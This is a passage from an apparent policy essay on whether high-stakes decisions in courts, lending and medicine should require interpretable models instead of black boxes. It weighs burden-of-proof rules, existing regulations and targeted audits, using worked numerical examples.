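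The argument from public justification applies specifically to the state. Citizens can't go elsewhere when a court or benefits office decides about them, so officials owe them reasons that they can examine and reject. An official could answer that the procedure justifies the decision, because the agency tested several models, published the error rates and chose the best. A hospital justifies a blood test in much the same way, without explaining its chemistry to each patient. That answer works if everyone agrees on what counts as an error and which facts the model may use. In criminal justice people disagree about both, and error rates alone don't show whether a model counts where people live against them. Public justification seems the strongest of the three arguments for accepting a real loss of accuracy, and it supports a stricter rule for courts than for private lenders.

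### Unexplained medicines and unexplained judges

The philosopher Alex John London makes the best-known case against giving up accuracy for explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. If patients accept drugs whose mechanism is unknown, it is hard to see why they should refuse a more accurate diagnosis because nobody can explain the model.

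Regulators require trials showing what an unexplained drug does to patients before they accept it, but developers have usually tested a black box only on old records. London's argument therefore supports a system like the one in the Swedish mammography trial much better than a hospital model that has only scored well on last year's data. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, that an unexplained drug can be dangerous in combination with another, and that the same could happen when one AI system diagnoses patients and a second decides who gets treatment. Defendants also can't refuse a risk score the way patients can usually refuse a drug.

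Fazelpour describes a compromise by Babic and colleagues, who would prioritize accuracy in diagnosis but accept a less accurate, interpretable model for allocating scarce resources, for the sake of fair procedure. Fazelpour objects to choosing models directly from a ranking of values, because how much a model's accuracy helps patients depends on how people use it. The objection is fair, but where a trial has shown that decisions are worse with the interpretable model, decision-makers still have to choose between transparency and better decisions.

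John Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decision-makers are opaque too, so demanding more transparency from algorithms is a double standard. Research on judges supports the comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail in which a two-factor rule best described how 75.5% of participants decided. They also cite a study of American trademark cases in which federal courts claimed to weigh up to thirteen factors but appeared to use two. A judge's stated reasons, like a post-hoc explanation of a black box, can thus misdescribe how the decision was made.

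Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is right in some situations. Several differences could justify one. A judge's bad habit affects the people who come before that judge, while a fault in a statewide score affects everyone, and no second judge will see the case differently. An appeal court can question a judge's reasoning and insist on better. Most importantly, developers can meet a demand for a transparent score, while nobody knows how to build a transparent judge. Zerilli and colleagues can rightly answer that a feasible demand may still sacrifice too much accuracy. But their comparison is most useful when a court is choosing between a model and an unaided judge. A mandate usually involves a choice between two models, and the opacity of judges is little help in making it.

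### What the public prefers

People strongly favour explanations when asked about them in isolation. In seven survey studies by Nussberger and colleagues, with 2,475 participants in total, people rated explanations as more than moderately important on average, even when told that the AI was accurate. One study compared twenty uses of AI, and participants thought explanations were most important for parole decisions.

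The answers changed when people had to give up accuracy to get explanations. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans, representative by age, race and gender, moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they preferred accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high, but the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. The definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have pushed people towards choosing accuracy. The five scenarios covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, so the study can't show whether people feel differently about criminal justice.

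Two British citizens' juries did consider that. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on 36 people, 18 in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing four scenarios. In each they chose between three systems, and the more accurate the system, the less it could explain. The votes were:

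| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For strokes, jurors thought that speed and accuracy would save lives and that patients seldom ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to learn what to change, and they doubted that the data were free of bias. The compromise that Babic and colleagues propose would give up accuracy for fair procedure when a resource is scarce. Donor kidneys are scarce, yet 33 of 36 jurors chose the system with no explanation, and some considered the more accurate system the fairer one.

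The jurors voted very differently on medicine and criminal justice, but there were 36 of them, and their votes depended on the evidence they heard. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the criminal justice witnesses were all experts, with no defendant among them. The organisers also chose accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. Jurors who would give up explanations to move from below expert accuracy to above it might not do so for a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Van der Veer and colleagues recommend setting rules separately for each domain, and the votes support that. A government that wants to know how much accuracy its citizens would give up for explanations should ask them about the actual gap, expressed as the number of extra people jailed or misdiagnosed each year.

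## Who must prove what

Once a legislature has decided how large an accuracy gap justifies a black box, it has to decide who must prove the size of the gap. Whoever bears that burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence will often be inconclusive, because gaps on tabular data are usually no more than one or two percentage points, and a test on 1,000 cases can easily be off by that much.

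### Five possible rules

A law on interpretable models could take any of these forms:

- a ban, under which only interpretable models are lawful, however accurate the black box is;
- a presumption, under which the deployer must use an interpretable model unless it shows that its black box is more accurate;
- a presumption with a margin, under which the black box must win by more than a set amount, such as one percentage point;
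- a reporting duty, under which the deployer may use any model but must publish how the best interpretable model it could build compares;
- a right of challenge, under which a black box stays in use until somebody produces an interpretable model that is as accurate, or nearly.

Deployers usually hold the data, because courts, lenders and hospitals keep records of past decisions and how they turned out. Under a presumption, a deployer needs those records to make its own case, so it gains nothing by withholding them. But a deployer can defeat a right of challenge by withholding the records, so that right does little good without a right to the data. Researchers could compare COMPAS with short rule lists because ProPublica had published the Broward County records. For heart monitoring by smartwatch, Rudin told the Senate that only the manufacturers have large-scale heart data from the watches,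 so researchers can neither evaluate the manufacturers' models nor build competing ones.

The rules also differ in whom they burden. A ban is the cheapest to enforce because it needs no comparison, but it harms the people whose cases a more accurate black box would have got right. Under either presumption, the deployer pays to build and test two models. A large bank can easily do this, but a rural county may not be able to and would then have to use an interpretable model. That may not be much of a hardship if the county can borrow a published points score from another county.

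A reporting duty costs the deployer about as much, but nobody has to approve the comparison, so its quality depends on whether critics read it. Under a right of challenge, the challenger pays for a model that benefits everyone who would have been subject to the black box. Few people have a reason to do that, and a defendant whose bail hearing is the next day has even less. Rudin has suggested replacing licence fees with a lump sum paid to developers of interpretable models, which would then be released to the public. Such a payment would also give challengers a reason to build these models.

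### How each rule treats the same result

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a black box is 1.5 points more accurate than the best interpretable model. The 95% interval for the gap was 0.8 to 2.2 points with 10,000 test cases, and −0.6 to 3.6 with 1,000. Suppose also that whoever bears the burden of proof must show that the whole interval falls on their side of the threshold.

| Rule | Who pays for the comparison | Black box with 10,000 cases | Black box with 1,000 cases | Who wins with no evidence |
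|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody | Fails | Fails | Interpretable model |
| Presumption, no margin | Deployer | Passes | Fails | Interpretable model |
| Presumption, margin of 1 point | Deployer | Fails | Fails | Interpretable model |
| Reporting duty | Deployer | Passes, with the gap on record | Passes, with the gap on record | Nobody: the deployer is in breach until it reports |
| Right of challenge, if the gap is under 1 point | Challenger | Passes | Passes | Black box |

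The presumption with a margin and the right of challenge both set the threshold at one point, but on the same evidence the black box is rejected under the presumption and allowed under the right of challenge. Because one point lies inside both intervals, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on each rule's default.

More data would help, but both sides would need a lot of it. If the true gap is 1.5 points and the two models disagree as often as in the example, a deployer with 1,000 test cases will fail to overcome the presumption without a margin about 72% of the time, even though its black box is better. It needs about 4,200 cases for an 80% chance of success, or about 37,600 if the margin is one point. A challenger whose interpretable model is exactly as accurate as the black box has only about a 15% chance of proving, with 1,000 cases, that the gap is under one point,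 and needs about 9,400 cases for an 80% chance. A national lender has that many records, but most counties and hospitals don't. For them, the choice of default will matter more than whether the margin is half a point or a whole point.

The default matters this much partly because a 95% interval is a demanding standard of proof. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. If every size of gap was equally plausible beforehand, the gap is about 93% likely to exceed one point given the larger test, and about 68% likely given the smaller one. By the civil standard, the black box would pass the presumption with a one-point margin in both columns of the table.

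A legislature that dislikes relying on the default could adopt that lower standard, but lucky results would then pass more often. With 1,000 cases and no true gap, the black box will appear to be more than a point ahead in nearly one test in five. A company that could test five versions, or one version in five counties, would have a good chance of getting the result it wanted. The lower standard is safe only if the company must register a single test in advance and accept the result.

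### Proving that no interpretable model exists

Rudin's first version of the mandate put the onus on organisations to produce black boxes only when no equally accurate interpretable model existed, but she did not say what evidence they would need. This could be read as liability after the event, where a company sells a black box at its own risk and pays if somebody later finds a good interpretable model.

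In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues restate the proposal more strictly. No one could use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless the deployer "can prove that no interpretable model exists with a similar accuracy". They expect that deployers would rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions under this rule. That is probably right, because nobody can prove that no such model exists. But this means the rule would also block a deployer whose black box was ten points more accurate than anything else.

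Nobody can search every interpretable model, because there is no complete list of what counts as interpretable. The survey itself argues that trying to list every measure of interpretability would be futile. Deployers could also miss a good interpretable model by searching badly. In the survey's example, which uses a standard test dataset called Monk 2, a decision-tree method from 1984 called CART produced a tree with 16 final branches that was right on 69.4% of test cases. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best possible balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with nine final branches that was right on 73.2%. A deployer who stopped at CART would have overstated the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes by almost four points. CART adds one question at a time and never goes back to fix a bad one, so its user can't tell how much accuracy it has missed.

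Read strictly, the 2021 version is therefore a ban. A legislature that wants a rebuttable presumption has to replace the impossible proof with a task that a deployer can complete. At least four tasks could qualify.

In a **documented search**, the deployer fits every form of model on the statute's list and logs what it tried, how long it tuned each model, and how it changed the data. Rudin and colleagues describe a quick test that could help set the length of the search. An analyst runs several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist. A regulator could then demand a long search, and accept a shorter one where the black box performs far better than the other models. However, the deployer profits if the search fails, and an inspector can check from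 the log how long it searched but not whether it wanted to succeed.

**An open contest.** Outsiders who can win a prize for succeeding have no such conflict. FICO's 2018 competition shows the value of publishing data and the limits of a deadline. By Rudin's account, it took until about 2022 for new algorithms to produce models of those data that matched deep learning and fitted on an index card. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to conclude in 2018 that no such model was possible because none had been found.

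Contests also need data, which hospitals and banks can't simply publish. Rudin points to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition programs that anyone may submit, and suggests extending these tests to other algorithms. A regulator could run contestants' programs on confidential records in the same way, though contestants would still need some data to build their models.

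**A certified optimum.** Rudin reports that CORELS took under a minute to certify its rule list for Broward County as the best of its kind. If the statute has a closed list of permitted forms, such a certificate comes close to proving a negative, but it covers the training cases and not future ones. Suppose the law permits lists of three rules that draw on 100 yes-or-no conditions. There are about 15.5 million such lists. If the best of them is wrong on 30% of n training cases, then with 95% confidence no list in the class has a true error rate below

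30% − √[ln(15,500,000 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n]

With 10,000 training cases, the formula subtracts 3.1 percentage points, so some list might be wrong only 26.9% of the time, and a deployer whose black box is wrong 27% of the time has not ruled out an equally good list. With 100,000 cases, the formula subtracts one point, so no list can be wrong less than 29% of the time, and the deployer has shown a gap of about two points for this kind of model. The formula probably overstates the uncertainty. Computing time is a harder limit. In 2021, methods for certifying decision trees could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs within about ten minutes, and their running time often grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The search may therefore be unable to handle a dataset large enough to make the certificate useful.

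**An approval that expires** would make the deployer repeat the search or contest every few years, because none of the other three can rule out a method that has yet to be invented. Idaho's courts already work this way with the tools that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2024) allows the state's courts to consider only tools that it has approved, with effect from 1 January 2025. It approved two, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment (the points score from the Dane County trial). Each approval lapses unless somebody validates the tool locally by 1 January 2030 and every five years after that, so doing nothing no longer keeps a tool in use. Local validation shows only whether a tool predicts well in Idaho, however, so a mandate would also have to require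 a fresh comparison with the alternatives.

Each of these substitutes makes up for weaknesses in the others, so a sensible rule would combine them. A deployer could get approval for five years if its own search and a funded contest had both failed to find an interpretable model within the margin. The deployer would also provide a certificate if the problem was small enough to allow one. This wouldn't prove that no such model exists, but it would give people who wanted to find one a fair chance.

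### Rules already in force

Regulators in several fields already require someone to justify a model that is hard to understand, but none of the rules below requires the proof in the 2021 restatement.

Banking has the nearest thing to a presumption with a margin. Large banks in the euro area may use their own models of borrowers' defaults to calculate how much capital they need, if their supervisor agrees. On 28 July 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) published a revised guide to these internal models that clarified the use of machine learning. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the new section aims to ensure that such models are adequately explainable and "that their performance justifies their complexity". A later revision keeps both expectations, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory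 guides on internal models*.

The guide puts the burden of proof on the bank, which holds the data and can afford the work. Justifying a model's complexity by its performance implies a comparison with a simpler model, and someone still has to decide how much better the complex model must perform. The guide is about whether banks hold enough capital, so any protection it gives refused applicants is incidental.

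American medical law allows opaque software but can subject it to more regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One of four conditions is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets this condition. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and that the output flag problems such as missing data for the patient in question.

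The FDA wants this information however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. It adds that clinicians will find it easier to understand the basis of a recommendation if they can see how the logic applied to their patient, which favours a points score. But a clinician could get everything on the FDA's list without being able to follow the calculation, so the guidance seems to leave room for a well-documented black box.

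Other parts of the test have little to do with interpretability. Software for urgent decisions fails because the clinician has no time to review anything, and software that analyses medical images or signals, such as heart traces, fails whether or not it is interpretable. A program that calculated a simple seizure score from brain recordings could therefore need FDA oversight, while a black box for planning routine care might escape it. Software that fails the test is still lawful, but its developer has to meet the rules for medical devices. A mandate could similarly give interpretable models a quicker route to approval. Developers would then have to decide whether a black box's gain in accuracy was worth the extra regulation, and they would have no reason to overestimate that gain.

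Idaho has the most direct statute on criminal justice. The section of the Idaho Code on *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) requires all such tools to be "transparent". The records the builder used to build or validate a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. When a court has considered a defendant's score, a party to the case may review the data and calculations behind it, and no builder or user can claim trade secrecy to block disclosure. In *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it the first state law of its kind. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 and was still in the code in 2026.

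The statute would require disclosure of a secret formula like the one behind COMPAS. It is much less clear that it would stop a county from using a model made of 500 boosted trees if the builder published them all. A defendant could argue that "transparent" must mean more than published, since the rest of the section already requires publication.

The bill's history is a warning to supporters of the 2021 restatement. As its sponsor recalls in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, the original text also required builders to prove that a tool was free of bias against protected groups before anyone used it. Resistance was greatest when it emerged that the tools could not pass. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* also reports that opponents objected to this requirement. The legislature amended the bill, and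 the section it enacted requires disclosure instead. Legislators who see that nobody can meet a burden of proof will tend to treat it as a ban and vote accordingly.

US credit law requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender has to name the main factors but need not explain how each one counted against her. A lender with a black box can produce this list with a post-hoc explanation method, and the applicant has no practical way to check it. The Act does not require anyone to compare the black box with an interpretable model.

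US discrimination law is more useful to a drafter because it moves the burden of proof back and forth. In employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker first shows that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes one group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt. A drafter could substitute "interpretable" for "less discriminatory" to create a right of challenge that starts only after the deployer has justified its own model. The challenger would also see the deployer's evidence before having to answer it, which would remove much of the problem with data.

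Anyone borrowing this scheme would need to check its current standing. An executive order of April 2025 could not repeal the statute, but it directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also proposed removing liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its lending rules.

### A right to a glass box

The fullest legal argument for putting the burden on the deployer concerns criminal cases, where the deployer is the state. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) propose a strong presumption that any AI used against a defendant must be interpretable, or a "glass box". To use a black box, the government would have to show "something like a compelling state interest". Garrett and Rudin (2023) had called this a "substantial burden" on the government.

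They base the presumption on rights that defendants in the United States already have. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help the defence, but they can't disclose a model's flaw if nobody understands the model well enough to find it. A party that calls an expert must show that the expert's method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably to the facts. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules of evidence emphasised that duty. A low average error rate may help show that the method is reliable, but it is weak evidence that the model worked in a particular defendant's case.

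Judges have often put the burden on the challenger. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court accepted DNA software although its developer had taken part in many of the studies supporting it. The court left it to the defence to show a "particularized" need for access to the code. This gives the defence a right to challenge the software without the information needed to do so. The requirement is also close to circular, because the defence may have to see the code to learn why it needs access.

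Courts can be wrong to presume that secret software works, as cases in which judges ordered disclosure show. In 2016 a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner reveal the code of its own DNA software. Concerns about its accuracy then came to light, and the city stopped using it. In New Jersey, outside experts found significant errors in a breathalyser's code after the state's supreme court ordered the manufacturer to disclose it. Critics of black boxes chose these cases, so the cases can't show how often secret software is faulty.

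They also all concern secrecy, which disclosure can end. For models that are too complicated to follow, Garrett and Rudin also need their claim that black boxes are no more accurate. They argue that the government can't have a compelling interest in using a black box that predicts no better than an interpretable model. That is a fair conclusion from the evidence about reoffending.

Garrett and Rudin's argument is less complete when the black box really is more accurate. They accept that a future system might have a powerful advantage, and would allow it if the government met a "high burden" of showing why it cannot use an interpretable model. The government would again have to prove a negative, and a court would need one of the same substitutes. The court would also have to decide how large the gain in accuracy must be. Avoiding 1,500 errors in 100,000 decisions would matter to the people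 otherwise kept in jail by mistake, but the standard gives a judge no way to tell whether 1,500 is enough or whether it would take 5,000. Judges would probably settle on different numbers, so a legislature that adopts the presumption should set the margin itself.

The presumption might amount to a ban on facial recognition. Garrett and Rudin would require interpretable models for most police investigations, and they call it appropriate that several dozen US localities have stopped using facial recognition while no glass-box system exists. They know of no US law or proposal that requires the technology to be interpretable. Even Washington State's detailed statute allows black boxes, though it requires agencies to publish accountability reports and tell defendants when they have used facial recognition.

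Garrett and Rudin also accept that the burden may depend on the purpose, and would require less of a face scanner that speeds travellers through an airport than of one that identifies suspects. In bail and parole, the measured accuracy gap is close to zero, the state holds the records, and it owes people reasons, so a presumption with a margin would sacrifice little accuracy and is easy to defend. The burden can also vary outside criminal law. Reading mammograms calls for a different rule, since AsymMirai lost accuracy on the related task of predicting future cancers. A presumption there could keep a life-saving system out of use for years while somebody gathers tens of thousands of cases. A reporting duty and a publicly funded contest would allow the gap to be measured while the system is in use.

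## Permitting black boxes under targeted audits

A regulator that permits a black box still has to control it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that a targeted audit is often a better way to do this than an interpretability mandate. A targeted audit checks a black box for the particular harm the regulator fears rather than for its average behaviour. Their argument is the most rigorous one against a mandate because they state exactly when a mandate would be the better choice.

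### A regulator who sees only a summary

The argument describes a game between a regulator and a firm that want slightly different things:

1. The regulator sets the rules.
2. The firm builds a prediction model and wants it to be as accurate as possible. The regulator also cares about something else, such as differences between racial groups or losses in a recession.
3. The firm's model is too complicated for the regulator to take in. She sees only a summary, which is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. It gives her one weight for each variable.
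4. She can require those weights to take certain values. The firm complies, and does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out.

Under a mandate, the firm may use only a linear formula with a few variables. The regulator can see the whole formula and dictate every weight, but the formula ignores everything about the applicant except those variables.

Each option leaves some error from the regulator's point of view. Call the firm's ideal model f and the regulator's ideal model r. Let U(h) be the average squared error that remains when the best linear formula with a few variables tries to reproduce h. The audited black box is better for the regulator exactly when

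U(f − r) < U(r)

The left side is the part of the regulator's disagreement with the firm that the summary leaves out, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal that a simple formula leaves out. A mandate is therefore best only when the regulator's ideal is easier to describe simply than her disagreement with the firm.

For example, suppose a lender and a regulator agree that a past default adds 10 percentage points to an applicant's risk, but disagree about a credit line secured on the applicant's home. The lender considers it a good sign and subtracts 2 points, while the regulator, who worries about recessions, would add 4. Each feature occurs in half of all applicants, independently of the other. The summary and the simple formula can each include only one feature.

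| Rule | What the regulator controls | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: a score based on past default | The whole score | 4 |
| General audit: a summary by past default | The weight on past default | 9 |
| Targeted audit: a summary by credit line | The weight on the credit line | 0 |

The mandated score ignores the credit line, so it is 2 points too high or too low for everybody. A general audit examines past default because that explains most of the model's behaviour, but nobody disagrees about past default. The 6-point dispute over the credit line remains unresolved, so every score is 3 points off. A targeted audit resolves that dispute and leaves the rest of the score to the lender's model. In this case, the black box is more accurate than the mandated score with a targeted audit, but less accurate with a general one.

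Requiring an interpretable model can even create a conflict between a tool's designer and its user. Suppose a vendor designs a screening tool for its own sample of patients, and a hospital with different patients wants to use it. If they agree about each patient's risk, a flexible model that gets every risk right suits them both. A simple formula has to give up accuracy on some patients to gain it on others, and the vendor and the hospital would choose different compromises. This result assumes that the flexible model has enough data to learn every risk correctly, which the chest X-ray network that learned to read the word "portable" had not done.

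### The lending study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit records of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the records, using 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within two years, and tested them on the rest. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and assumed that the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. The imagined regulator wanted scores to be accurate and, on average, similar for minority and non-minority borrowers. The audits and the simple models all used five variables.

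| Model | Approval gap between groups (points) | Average score gap (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, no audit | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Black box, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Black box, targeted audit | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted audit removed the approval gap, and the audited model still predicted better than either simple model. (The paper's introduction says a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but the results show a fall from 4.5 points to 1.8, or to 1.0 if the regulator chooses the weights.) The general audit mostly used signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which the borrower had ever fallen behind, while the targeted audit used variables that differ more between groups, such as the borrower's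 average credit card limit.

Under the targeted audit, approval rates were equal, but minority borrowers' predicted chance of repaying was still 4.0 points lower on average. This gap would matter if the lender used the scores to set interest rates or changed its approval cut-off.

For this regulator, the black box without an audit was only marginally better than the simple model she would have chosen. Nearly all of her gain came from the audit, so permitting black boxes but auditing them badly would have brought her almost no benefit.

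The simple models in the study were also weak. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, so about 85% of the accuracy lost by the lender's simple model came from the five-variable cap rather than from giving up boosted trees. A logistic regression on all the variables ranked 863 of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers correctly, compared with 867 for the trees. Nobody can follow 518 weights, but the study didn't test a model of intermediate complexity, such as an additive model with a dozen curves. Blattner and colleagues report that their results held with more than five variables, but those simple models were still linear. The study is good evidence against limiting lenders to a very short linear formula, but much weaker evidence against a mandate that permits the interpretable models Rudin recommends.

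The audit also raised the black box's error by about 10%, to the level of a logistic regression whose only input was a commercial credit score.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The targeted audit cut the black box's recession error from 0.178 to 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model. But it made predictions worse in good times, which the study gives 80% of the weight in the lender's error, with 20% for bad times. The lender's error is 0.131 under the targeted audit, 0.123 with the simple model it would pick for itself, and 0.142 with the simple model the regulator would dictate. Blattner and colleagues say that both sides prefer the audited black box to any simple model, but on these figures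 the lender would prefer it only to the regulator's choice.

### When the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that the regulator knows which harm to look for. She often does in lending, because discrimination and reckless credit are old problems. In a new field she may not, and then she is likely to run something like the general audit in the example, which did worse than the mandate. Nobody would have thought to audit an intensive care model for its use of priests' visits, and people found that fault because they could read the model.

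Auditors can widen the search by running the model on invented or selected cases. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) compare this with a bank stress test. It examines how the model treats a few people, rather than how it treats a few variables, as the summary does. An auditor could, for instance, submit two applicants who differ only in postcode, but would first have to think of testing postcode.

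The theory also assumes that the summary is accurate. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations may not match the model, which is a serious reason not to give a refused applicant five weights as the grounds for her refusal. It is a weaker objection to an audit, because the regulator is measuring the model's average behaviour, and the weights measure that exactly if the regulator calculates them itself from the model in use.

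If the firm supplies the summary, Rudin's objection applies in full. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, warn that explanations of black boxes can change drastically after a small change in the data, that there is no accepted way to measure whether they are correct, and that misleading ones can look plausible. Even a true summary is incomplete, since many different models share the same five weights. A lender that wanted to avoid a particular group would have a motive to hide something in the other 513 variables, unlike the firm in the theory, which wants only accurate predictions.

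Finally, the conflict of interest has to be moderate, or simple enough for the summary to capture. Suppose the lender in the example also adds points for the half of applicants who live in certain postcodes, and the regulator thinks it should add none. Her audit still covers only the credit line. If the lender adds 2 points, the audit leaves a squared error of 1, below the mandate's 4. If it adds 6 points, the audit leaves 9 and the mandate is better. The two errors are equal at 4 points.

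The other side of the inequality, U(r), matters just as much. It measures what the regulator loses by insisting on a simple model, so it plays much the same role as the accuracy gap. On data like FICO's, where additive models did as well as any black box, a U(r) that allowed such models would be close to zero, and an audit would have to remove almost all of the conflict to do as well. Gillis and colleagues accept that restricting firms to simple models can be best when the loss is small or the conflict severe. The theorem therefore supports Rudin's rule where her evidence is good, but counts against it where the black box is much more accurate and the regulator knows which harms to look for.

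### Accountability without transparency

The case for audits is part of a broader position that the state can hold a firm accountable for what its model does even if no one understands how the model works. Gillis and colleagues compare this with car safety in the United States, where regulators set standards that a car design must meet before production and can order recalls if cars on the road prove dangerous.

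The comparison works only if failures come to light, as car crashes do. Cancers that a screening programme misses usually appear later, so a health service can count them. But a lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, and a court never learns whether someone it kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble. In lending and bail, then, auditors can see the errors that cost the lender money or endanger the public, but mostly can't see the errors that harm the person being judged. That person also gets no reasons to contest. Accountability without transparency is therefore a poor basis for regulating bail, though it works well for mammography.

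### What financial regulators are considering

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a version of this bargain for banks and insurers. (The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published their paper, but the views are the authors' own.) They would let a firm use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the regulator's explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The firm would have to show this by comparing the models in a range of scenarios. In effect, they presume in favour of simpler models unless a complex one performs better by a large enough margin, though they do not say how large the margin should be.

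In return, the firm would accept frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model's outputs stay stable. It would also accept continuous monitoring, stricter control of data and more human oversight. Circuit breakers would stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. The bank would have to be ready to stop using a model quickly where its failure could seriously harm customers or the bank itself.

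They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. A supervisor could allow black boxes only for certain kinds of exposure, or set a floor on the capital requirement, which would limit the damage a model could do even if nobody understood it. Other fields could copy the idea. For example, a lender might use a black box to approve people whom its points score would refuse, but never to refuse people whom the points score would approve. Every refused applicant could then read at least one reason for the decision, although an auditor would still need to check which groups got the extra approvals.

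Insurance supervisors give firms more discretion. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests in a July 2025 paper that insurers consider simpler models when risks are high or explanation tools are limited. It recommends guardrails and human oversight for complex systems that cannot be made as explainable as desired.

Three US banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes the new approach as risk-based. According to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, the new guidance is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models such as boosted trees but excludes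 generative AI. The FDA's January 2026 guidance likewise leaves opaque medical software lawful but can subject it to more regulation.

### What a permitted black box should owe

A statute that admits black boxes could attach five conditions.

Before a model is released, the regulator should run the finished version on a standard set of cases and compare the results for each group. Small deployers have too few applicants to do this reliably themselves. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, a fifth of them from a minority, and approves 80% overall. The 95% confidence interval for the approval gap would extend about 6 points either way, so the lender could easily miss a gap as large as the 4.5 points in the lending study. With 50,000 credit files, the interval would extend about 0.9 points either way. A regulator with a large set of files could test every lender's model on it, because a model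 can score people who never applied to that lender.

An independent auditor needs to run the model in use rather than read a report about it. Vendors may resist. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half of the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Under guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat a third-party model that it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. A milder mandate would let a deployer buy a black box only if the contract allows the regulator's auditor to run it.

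After release, the deployer should repeat the tests on its real decisions and report the results, because applicants and economic conditions change. It should also agree in advance on the results that would trigger an investigation, such as an approval gap above 2 points for two quarters in a row.

Holding firms liable based only on outcomes can punish bad luck and make them too cautious. Gillis and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that chooses between a risky and a conservative lending rule after seeing data about the economy. The regulator wants the risky rule, which gives more people credit, unless the data show that a downturn is certain.

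| Regime | Regulator's benefit | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Check of the model before release | 2.75, less the cost of the check | 3.75 |
| Check only after a bad outcome | 2.75, less a quarter of that cost | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender choose the conservative rule every time, so the regulator gains nothing and the lender loses. In the last regime, the regulator investigates after a bad outcome and punishes the lender only if the lender's data had shown that the risky rule was a mistake. This is the cheapest way to get the right decisions, and it resembles a negligence rule. A lighter penalty for bad outcomes would also have worked in this example, but the regulator would have to know how light to make it. Waiting for a bad outcome means that somebody is harmed first, so the regulator should pay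 for the check before release when the harm is severe or irreversible.

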